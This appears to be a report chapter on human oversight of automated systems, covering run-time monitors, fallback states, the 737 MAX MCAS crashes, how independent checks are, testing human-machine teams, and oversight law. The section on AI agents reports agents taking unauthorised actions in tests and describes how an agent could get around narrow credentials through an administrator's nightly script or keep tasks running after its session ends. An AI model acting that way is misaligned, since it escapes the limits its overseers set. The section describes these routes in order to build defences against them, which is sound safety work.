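Suppose a learned program steers the delivery robot, and the boundary it must not cross is the top of a staircase. The backup controller does nothing except brake, slowing the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks the robot's speed and position every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to grip. The switch point is the distance from the stairs at which the monitor must hand control to the backup:

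switch point = *v*² / (2*a*) + *v* × (0.2 + 0.3) + margin

Here *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. The first term is the braking distance. The second is the distance the robot travels before the next check and before the brakes grip. The margin allows for errors in measuring the robot's position.

| Speed | Before the next check | Before the brakes grip | Braking distance | Margin | Switch point |
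|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | 0.5 m | 2.8 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.9 m | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 5.0 m |

A robot moving at 3 metres per second, one metre from the stairs, has not yet broken any rule, but it can no longer be stopped from falling. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. They distinguish the states in which the machine has not yet crossed the boundary from the smaller set in which it can still avoid crossing it. The monitor has to keep the robot inside the smaller set, so it must switch well before the robot reaches the boundary.

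This also affects what "safe" should mean in the basic switching rule from *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022). The monitor predicts the machine's state one step ahead, passes on the command if that state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup. If "safe" meant only that the robot was still on the corridor floor, the monitor would not switch to the backup until the stairs were 0.6 metres away, and the robot would go over the edge at full speed before the brakes gripped.

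#### How the monitor can fail

The calculation depends on assumptions about the robot's braking and speed. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the braking distance at top speed doubles to 6 metres and the switch point moves back to 8 metres. A monitor that still used 5 metres could let the robot reach the stairs at almost 2 metres per second. The table also assumes that the robot doesn't speed up between checks. If it can, the monitor has to use the highest speed the robot could reach before the next check.

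Engineers could assume that the floor is always wet, but the monitor would then interrupt the robot needlessly on dry floors. How much unnecessary interruptions matter depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, because people can usually take the stairs, whereas failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious.

A monitor can instead recalculate the safe limits as conditions change. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), rules worked out in advance take little computing but may be too cautious, while more elaborate checks during operation allow the machine more freedom but may not finish in time on a small onboard computer. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks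 during operation. This helps when the backup is too complex to verify, but safety then depends even more on those checks.

Control can also switch back and forth between the learned program and the backup. The robot brakes, the monitor classifies it as safe again, and the learned program accelerates towards the stairs. To prevent this, the backup can keep control until the robot meets a separate release condition, such as turning away from the stairs. Another kind of filter avoids abrupt switching by changing the command only as much as safety requires, so the robot would slow gradually as it approached the stairs.

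None of these methods works if the position reading is wrong. If a faulty sensor places the robot 10 metres further from the stairs than it is, the monitor will not act. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible, but these checks can miss a reading that is plausible but wrong.

### Safe fallback states

The backup controller needs a safe state to put the machine in, so that a fault doesn't lead to an accident while the machine waits for help or repair. Hobbs and colleagues list a few possibilities: a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids a collision.

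A fallback such as stopping or pulling over fails when the surroundings make it dangerous. A robot that stops in front of a fire door blocks people's escape, and a circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because its software treated pulling over as safe. Designers therefore have to specify when each fallback is safe and for how long.

Switching a machine off is often the wrong response when its program fails. A patient who depends on noradrenaline could die if the pump stopped whenever this happened. The pump could instead sound an alarm and hold the last rate a nurse confirmed. The program's own last rate would be riskier, since the fault may already have affected it. A held rate protects the patient for only a few minutes, so the hospital still needs a nurse nearby.

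The machine must also be able to reach the fallback state when some of its parts have failed. A spring should apply the delivery robot's brakes when the power goes off, because brakes that need power would fail along with the motor.

### Stop controls

A stop control lets a person end the machine's actions when the automatic safeguards have not. It should cut off the machine's power or authority directly, because a stop request sent through a faulty program may have no effect. The stop should stay in force until a person deliberately restores control.

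A stop control, unlike the other safeguards here, works only if someone recognises the problem and knows which control to use. Stopping can also leave a task half finished, so people need to know what state the machine will be in afterwards.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a single faulty sensor on each aircraft activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which had too much authority. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

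The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as an approach to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to restore the required feel (FAA, 2020). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

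#### One sensor and repeated commands

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor". A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody detected the error before the flight.

A pilot could counter MCAS with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, regardless of how far it had already moved. If a pilot reversed 2 degrees of each full command, then after ten commands the stabiliser would be 5 degrees from where it started, although no single command had exceeded the limit. The FAA found that repeated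 commands could leave the crew unable to counter the stabiliser with the control column alone.

A hearing memo by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) states that MCAS activated more than two dozen times during the 11-minute Lion Air flight. On the Ethiopian flight, it activated four times in about six minutes, according to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

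#### What the pilots did not know

A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how the 737 MAX had won approval. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team found that information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training was not fully aware of the system. The team also found that MCAS had grown from a "relatively benign" system for high-speed turns into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speed, and that Boeing didn't consistently update the safety assessments to match.

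The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents about these changes, including the large increase in MCAS's ability to lower the nose (AIN, 2020). AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and the Indonesian investigators found that they did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it.

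The aircraft did have a stop control, a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and the crew used the switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could deal with the failure. However, according to the House committee's staff, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. The flight is therefore weak evidence of how a normal crew of two would cope. The captain didn't record the use of the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

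#### The redesign

The FAA required that safe flight should no longer depend on how quickly the crew responded to any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Boeing's main changes are examples of the safeguards described above:

| Original design | Revised design | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and block MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Second check |
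| MCAS could repeat its command after the pilot used the trim switch | MCAS activates once, then not again until the angle has returned to low | Limit on repetition |
| Each command ignored the stabiliser's current position | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column | Limit on the total |
| A rare computer fault required prompt action by the pilots | A monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down wrong commands | Run-time monitor |

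Blocking MCAS is an acceptable fallback because the aircraft seldom flies in conditions where it needs the system. Boeing also revised or added eight pilot procedures and proposed more training, but these measures no longer have to make up for a system that can overpower the crew.

### When two checks are independent

A second check prevents harm by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose 1,000 errors occur and each of two checks misses 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second check misses 10 of the 100 errors the first one missed, so 1% of the total get through both. But if the second check misses half of those 100 errors, 50 get through, or 5% of the total. In both cases, each check misses 10% of errors when tested alone.

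The formula is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition. A different kind of check that misses 20% of errors, independently of the first check, would let only 2% through, compared with 5% for the more accurate check that shares the first one's weaknesses.

Checks share weaknesses when they use the same sensor, training data or information. Comparing the 737 MAX's two sensors would catch one bad sensor, but not two that a workshop had miscalibrated by the same amount. Two pilots can also make the same mistake, which limits the value of cross-checks between them. Even checks with nothing in common may miss the same errors if some errors are hard to detect.

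Anthropic's test of dangerous commands gives one measurement of this overlap. The automatic check let through 116 commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have refused about 16 of these. They refused six, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

An organisation can make checks more independent by basing them on different evidence. One program might examine an agent's command while another compares the files in a test copy before and after the command runs. Asking a second copy of the same language model to review the command would probably add less, because it is likely to miss the same problems.

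### Limits for AI agents

In 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took actions that nobody had authorised, and a human reviewer stopped the most serious ones. A reviewer won't always be watching, so an organisation should also limit what an agent can do on a computer.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to repair faults in its booking software. *Narrow credentials* would let the agent read the program's code and change a copy of it, but not open patients' records or send messages. The clinic could make the credentials expire after an hour, so a forgotten session can't continue overnight. Credentials fail if the agent can use another account's permissions. For example, an agent that can't delete bookings might be able to edit a script that an administrator's account runs every night, and make the script delete them.

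An *isolated workspace* is a separate computer, or a sealed-off part of one, where the agent can run commands without affecting the live system. The clinic can fill it with invented patient records and restore it from a saved copy if the agent damages it. Isolation fails if the builders overlooked a connection to the outside, such as a folder shared with the live system. It also stops protecting the clinic once someone copies the agent's code out, so the clinic has to test that code before using it.

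A run-time monitor is harder to build for an agent than for the delivery robot. Speed and braking rate determine where the robot can stop, but no similar formula predicts what a command will do when it runs a program the monitor hasn't examined. The clinic can still identify the last point at which it can undo everything. If the agent is moving bookings to a new database, that point comes just before the agent deletes the old one. The monitor should block the deletion until a separate check has confirmed that the new database is complete.

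If something goes wrong, the safe fallback is to cancel the agent's credentials and restore the saved copy. Closing the agent's window is not enough, because tasks it has started or scheduled may keep running. The clinic should be able to cancel the credentials from an account the agent cannot reach.

The clinic can then reserve *human approval* for irreversible actions, which also reduces approval fatigue. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions a day, four of them irreversible, and a reviewer has 40 minutes. She could spend eight seconds on every action or ten minutes on each irreversible one. The extra time doesn't guarantee a careful review, so the clinic should keep its other limits in place even for actions she approves.

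This arrangement depends on sorting the actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if a recent backup exists, and sending an email to patients is irreversible. The clinic should treat any action it has not classified as irreversible. It should also review the whole list whenever it gives the agent new permissions, because a limit that was adequate when the agent could only repair a copy may be too loose once it can change the live system.

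## Testing the team before and after deployment

Technical limits reduce the harm an error can do, but an organisation also needs to know how many errors its staff will catch. It can't learn this by testing the machine alone. Suppose the hospital's X-ray program is right on 95% of past images, and the hospital plans to release its reports after ten minutes unless a radiologist holds them. Patients' results will then depend on how many wrong reports she holds and how many right ones she changes. The hospital can't learn those numbers by testing her alone either, because she may read an image differently after seeing the program's report. *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about defence systems, where testers cannot predict a team's performance from knowledge of its members alone.

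### Four comparisons

The hospital needs to measure the radiologist alone, the program alone, the two together, and the arrangement it wants to replace. It cannot test for synergy without a score for the program alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues found was missing from most experiments on generative AI. The existing arrangement needs its own measurement because it may not be one person working alone. Breast screening, for example, uses two readers.

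Measuring how well people already do a task can change what they expect of a machine. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* describes a study at Unity Health Toronto in which physicians predicted which patients would die in hospital or need intensive care. They were right less than a third of the time. This result made clinicians more willing to accept a prediction program and gave them a standard to judge it by. But a program could beat that standard and still be wrong too often for clinicians to act on its predictions.

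If the same radiologist reads each image with and without the program, she may remember it the second time. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* therefore recommends that researchers report the order of the readings and the time between them. It also recommends reporting how they chose the cases and how experienced the readers were.

### From past cases to ordinary use

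No single test can answer every question, so organisations usually work through a sequence:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The AI processes past cases with known answers | Accuracy on those cases, including rare ones | Whether it works on today's data, or how people respond |
| Simulation with people | Staff work through realistic cases, some with machine errors | How they respond to errors too dangerous to allow in real work | How they behave when the work is routine and the consequences are real |
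| Silent trial | The AI processes live cases, but nobody making decisions sees its output | Whether it works with local equipment and patients | Its effect on decisions |
| Limited release | A few staff use it, with extra checks | Practical problems and common errors | Rare harm, or whether outcomes improve |
| Randomised or staged trial | Chance decides who uses it, or when each site starts | Whether it changes outcomes | Rare harm, or effects that appear after the trial |
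| Continued monitoring | Staff track errors and outcomes in everyday use | Changes over time | What caused them, without a comparison group |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar sequence. It adds a second retrospective test on patients from other places and later periods, because a program may have learned patterns specific to the hospital that supplied its training data.

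A silent trial, in which a program runs on new cases without clinicians seeing its results, can reveal failures that a test on past data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. The program scored 0.90 on past images, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a silent trial on 523 new kidney scans, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as blocked.

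The children in the silent trial were younger than those in the training data, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. The researchers first adjusted the program for these differences, which barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85.

After retraining the program, the researchers needed new cases to check the repair, because they had used the first silent trial to find the fault. In a second silent trial, the program scored 0.91. It caught 97% of blocked kidneys but also flagged 46% of unblocked ones. Only a test with clinicians could show whether they would use a program with so many false alarms well or learn to ignore it.

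A silent trial may also be the last chance to measure a warning system's accuracy reliably. Once nurses see the warnings, they may treat a patient early enough to prevent the predicted emergency, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. But hospitals seldom publish this evidence. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review of 14 such systems in clinical use, and accuracy after introduction had been reported for only one of them.

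A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that a new arrangement changes outcomes, but the testers have to decide what to randomise. If nurses on one ward use a warning system for only half their patients, what they learn from it may affect how they treat the others. Testers can avoid this by randomising whole groups. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes such a trial of CONCERN, a system that calculates an hourly risk score from how often nurses check on a patient. Randomising groups requires more patients, because those on the same ward share staff and routines. In a staged trial, every ward eventually gets the system, in random order, and testers have to allow for other improvements that happen during the rollout.

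### How much worse is acceptable?

A new arrangement can be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate, for instance because it saves time. The hospital then needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The MASAI trial's 20% limit on extra interval cancers was such a margin.

Suppose radiologists now miss 5% of fractures, and the hospital would accept up to one percentage point more in return for faster reports. A trial might give any of these results:

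| Change in miss rate (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.2 points (−0.5 to +0.9) | Non-inferior, because the interval excludes a rise of 1 point |
| +0.6 points (+0.3 to +0.9) | Worse, but within the margin |
| 0 points (−6 to +6) | Inconclusive |
| +2.0 points (+1.2 to +2.8) | Worse than the margin allows |

The inconclusive result could come from a trial with 100 fractures in each group and five misses in each. The hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the miss rate might have doubled. To narrow the confidence interval to one percentage point either side, it would need about 3,650 fractures in each group. Even then, a new arrangement exactly as good as the old one would pass only half the time, because random variation would make it look slightly worse the other half.

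Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. In a hospital group that treats 10,000 fractures a year, a rise of one percentage point in the miss rate means 100 more missed fractures. The group should keep comparing each software update with the original arrangement, not only with the previous version, because five updates could each pass a test with a one-point margin and together raise the miss rate by almost five points.

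### What to measure

Outcomes such as deaths, injuries and late diagnoses matter most, but they may take years to appear and have many causes. Testers therefore also measure error detection, which is the share of the machine's wrong answers that people correct. They measure false overrides too, the share of its right answers that people change to wrong ones. They need both figures because a radiologist who held back every report would catch every error but also hold back every correct report. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the same logic to airport screeners, who can stop or miss a dangerous bag and clear or needlessly stop a harmless one.

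Testers should time the whole task. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* points out that a program may analyse a scan in under a minute, but data transfer, unusable images and the clinician's review can make the whole process much longer. A workload questionnaire can show whether people saved time only by working harder.

A supervisor can also get the right result without understanding the situation. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests her understanding directly. Testers freeze a simulation at times she cannot predict, hide the displays and ask questions. They might ask a nurse supervising the noradrenaline program:

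- What is the patient's blood pressure now?
- Why has it been falling?
- What will it be in five minutes if the pump rate stays the same?

The testers compare each nurse's answers with those of experts who have full information about the simulated patient. If most nurses know the pressure but not why it is falling, the hospital needs to help them find the cause rather than enlarge the number on the screen.

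*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 measurement tools and found the most evidence for SAGAT. It detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. An alternative in which people answer questions while they continue working did so in only 64%. These figures measure the tools' sensitivity only if the expected differences were real, and they may be too high if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no difference.

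Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but a nurse who has lost track of the patient's condition may not know it. The ratings seldom match SAGAT scores and may instead reflect confidence or workload.

SAGAT works best when testers analyse each kind of question separately. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* reports a flight-simulator test with 38 questions over six pauses, but combines all the answers into one score. That score could hide the fact that a participant read the instruments correctly but couldn't predict what the aircraft would do next. SAGAT also needs a simulator, because testers must pause the task to ask questions, and they can't pause the treatment of a real patient.

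### Joint activity testing

A team's average score depends on which cases the testers choose. If the machine is right on nearly all of them, the testers learn little about what people do when it is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University developed *joint activity testing* to address this. They test people and the machine together on cases of varying difficulty, with machine output that ranges from correct to badly misleading. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that measuring how performance changes as the challenge increases helps them anticipate situations they haven't tested.

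In one test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI or with an AI's prediction of the risk of an emergency, its notes highlighting relevant data, or both. They performed well if they rated their concern higher for patients who were heading for an emergency and lower for the others.

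*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Morey, Rayo and David Woods, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss would mean that participants' ratings no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) adds that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the wrong prediction.

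The drop is striking, but nearly all the participants were students, and rating concern about a past case is different from deciding whether to call a doctor. Twelve nurses are too few to show whether experienced staff are better at resisting bad predictions. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) calls the group's work promising but not yet definitive. The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

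The hospital could still use the idea to examine its X-ray program. These invented results show what an average can hide:

| Image | Program's answer | Cases per 1,000 | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | 850 | 95% correct | 99% correct |
| Easy | Wrong | 20 | 95% | 70% |
| Hard | Right | 100 | 65% | 90% |
| Hard | Wrong | 30 | 65% | 20% |

Overall, the radiologist is right on 95% of cases with the program and 91% without it. But on the 50 cases where the program is wrong, she gets 20 right with it and would get about 38 right alone. A random sample of 200 cases would include only about ten that the program gets wrong, so the testers should deliberately collect more of them. They can then look for a remedy, such as asking her to read hard images before she sees the program's answer.

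### Seeded errors

After deployment, the hospital can't count the errors that everyone missed, but it can place known faults among real cases and count how many of them its staff catch. Airports have done this for years. Screeners rarely see a real bomb, so software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback, and her employer records how many of these images she detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

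The score is misleading if screeners can recognise the fake images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% appeared unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. Images with loose items in a tray appeared unrealistic far more often (65%) than those with a bag (8%).

Seeded errors can also change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a letter T that appeared on 10% of screens. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added screens that always contained one. In a second experiment, students searched for two letters, and detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often on the added screens. A hospital that seeds only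 missed fractures may therefore make its radiologists better at finding fractures while learning little about whether they would notice a collapsed lung. If it stops seeding, their detection of fractures may fall again.

The hospital can seed an error safely by showing the radiologist a false report while keeping the correct one ready to send, whatever she decides. The false report should copy errors that the program has made, including subtle ones. Anthropic's test of permission prompts worked similarly.

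### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the radiologists catch 150 of 200 seeded errors, or 75%. The approximate 95% interval is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

Their true detection rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. The hospital would need four times as many seeded errors to halve the width of that interval.

The total can also hide a weak operator. If ten radiologists each saw 20 errors, nine might have caught 16 each and the tenth only six, which also adds up to 150. Catching six out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 54%, so the hospital should test the tenth radiologist further before drawing conclusions about her. In the meantime, it could have a colleague share her queue.

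Rare harm requires far more cases. If each trial has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without harm, the rate of harm could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none causes harm, and about 4,700 if one does.

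The trials must also be independent. Ten radiologists who each read the same 300 images produce 3,000 readings, but those readings don't test any kind of fault that is missing from the images. To show that a harm occurs no more than once in a million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without it, so it has to test each safeguard separately instead.

### Good results that don't last

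People who know they are being tested, like the pilots in Casner's simulator, may concentrate harder, and those who volunteer for a trial may be unusually keen or skilled. The hospital can tell staff that it will seed errors, but not when. It can also compare how long they spend on each image during the trial and afterwards. If the average falls from 40 seconds to 15, the detection rate from the trial probably no longer applies.

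A short study can miss growing trust in a program. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied rejected far fewer of the program's findings by the second year, and a three-month trial would have missed most of that change. Repeating the seeded-error test every few months would help show whether radiologists have learned when the program is right or have become careless. If they have learned, they should catch at least as large a share of the seeded errors as before.

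Software updates can make earlier test results obsolete. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* notes that the reporting standards for trials of medical AI require researchers to state the system's version. Even a more accurate version can make the team worse if it fails on different cases, because staff will be watching for the old errors. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that patching a fault can introduce new ones, and recommend helping staff recognise and recover from errors that testing has missed. If a supplier can change its model remotely, the hospital's contract should require notice and a way to keep the old version running during a retest.

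### When to retest or withdraw

Not every change requires the whole sequence again. The hospital can match the test to the part of the arrangement that has changed:

| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software version, alert threshold or display | Retrospective test, then a simulation that includes machine errors |
| New scanner, file format or group of patients | Silent trial |
| Fewer staff, more cases per person or less experienced staff | Simulation and seeded errors at the new workload |
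| More authority for the machine, such as sending reports without approval | The whole sequence |

Poor results should also trigger action, and the hospital should set the limits before anyone has a reason to dispute them. Suppose its radiologists normally catch 75% of seeded errors and it seeds 40 a month, so they should catch about 30. If their true rate is still 75%, they will catch 24 or fewer in only about one month in 40. If it has fallen to 60%, they will catch 24 or fewer in slightly more than half of all months. One month with 24 or fewer catches could therefore trigger extra checks and another round of seeded errors, and a second poor result could suspend the arrangement.

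Some events justify suspension without waiting for statistics, such as a serious injury that the supervisor should have prevented, or a new kind of error that she cannot detect. The hospital may be able to limit the suspension to the affected cases, for instance by sending all children's X-rays straight to radiologists, but only if it has kept enough radiologists to read them. The radiologists should also re-read the affected reports sent out since the last satisfactory test.

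## Legal duties of human oversight and who is held responsible

The main rules on human oversight require a person who can understand the machine and overrule it. They are much less clear about whether anyone has to show that this person catches the machine's errors, and about who is responsible for the harm when they miss one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For the X-ray program, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

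According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
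- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software company might build in the ten-minute hold on reports and tell the hospital how many reports one radiologist can supervise. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, monitor the program and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

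These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The X-ray program probably falls under the later date because it is a medical device.

The Act's clause on automation bias may achieve little. Warnings did not prevent the crashes in the Volvo study, and Skitka's training did not help people notice events the machine failed to flag. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act treats automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs. That wording fits a wrong report better than a missing alarm, because when an alarm is missing the supervisor has no output to distrust.

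Article 14 also doesn't mention time or workload, so it doesn't expressly rule out giving a radiologist four seconds for each report. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't "effective", but the hospital can't tell from the text how many reports are too many. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether the radiologist presses it in time requires planting errors to test her.

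For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

### Aviation and weapons

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Act requires EU aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and wants a framework it can later extend to more parts of aviation. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025 and still called it a proposal in its paper for the September 2026 conference, so airlines and manufacturers don't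 yet have to follow it.

In that paper, EASA asks for a workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible only if the verification works, and an engineer who approves 200 outputs an hour is not a substitute for evidence about the tool. For advanced automation, EASA says regulators should ask who remains responsible for a decision, but it leaves the answer to each case.

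The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires displays that operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request further input from an operator.

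The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. They don't have to review supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against equipment, such as missiles, in very fast or numerous attacks. Patriot's automatic mode was built for such attacks, which leave operators the least time to check anything.

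An unnamed defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's 2023 text is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" has no formal definition, and that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

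The wording may already have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

Congress may also define the standard in law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

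| | Article 14 | EASA's approach | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must be able to do | Understand, override and stop the system | Carry out a workable role, including override and recovery | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
| Evidence about the people | Oversight must be "effective", with no set detection rate | In proportion to the risk and the reliance on the system | A demonstration before use, for weapons that need senior approval |
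| Status | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Specifications proposed in November 2025 | Update due by September 2026 |

The directive is vaguest about what standard must be met but most explicit about the need to prove it has been met. Before approving a weapon, the senior officials must verify that its displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. Article 14 has no equivalent step.

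### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that oversight rules without such proof can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable, since a person appears to have the final say. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person overseeing it.

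Suppose a benefits office uses a program that wrongly flags 100 honest claimants for fraud each month. Caseworkers review every flag and clear 30 of the claimants, so the other 70 lose their payments. The office can truthfully tell the public that a trained official with the power to override the program made each decision.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. The benefits office would have to publish the figure of 30 in 100 before it accused anyone.

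The evidence on missed errors supports this proposal better than it supports a general claim that oversight fails. In data from Campagner and colleagues, clinicians corrected most of the AI's errors on some tasks but fewer than a third on another. Legislators can't know in advance which result a new arrangement will resemble, which is a good reason to require a test of each one. But a small agency may struggle to pay for testing, and no practical test will reveal how often staff miss a very rare error.

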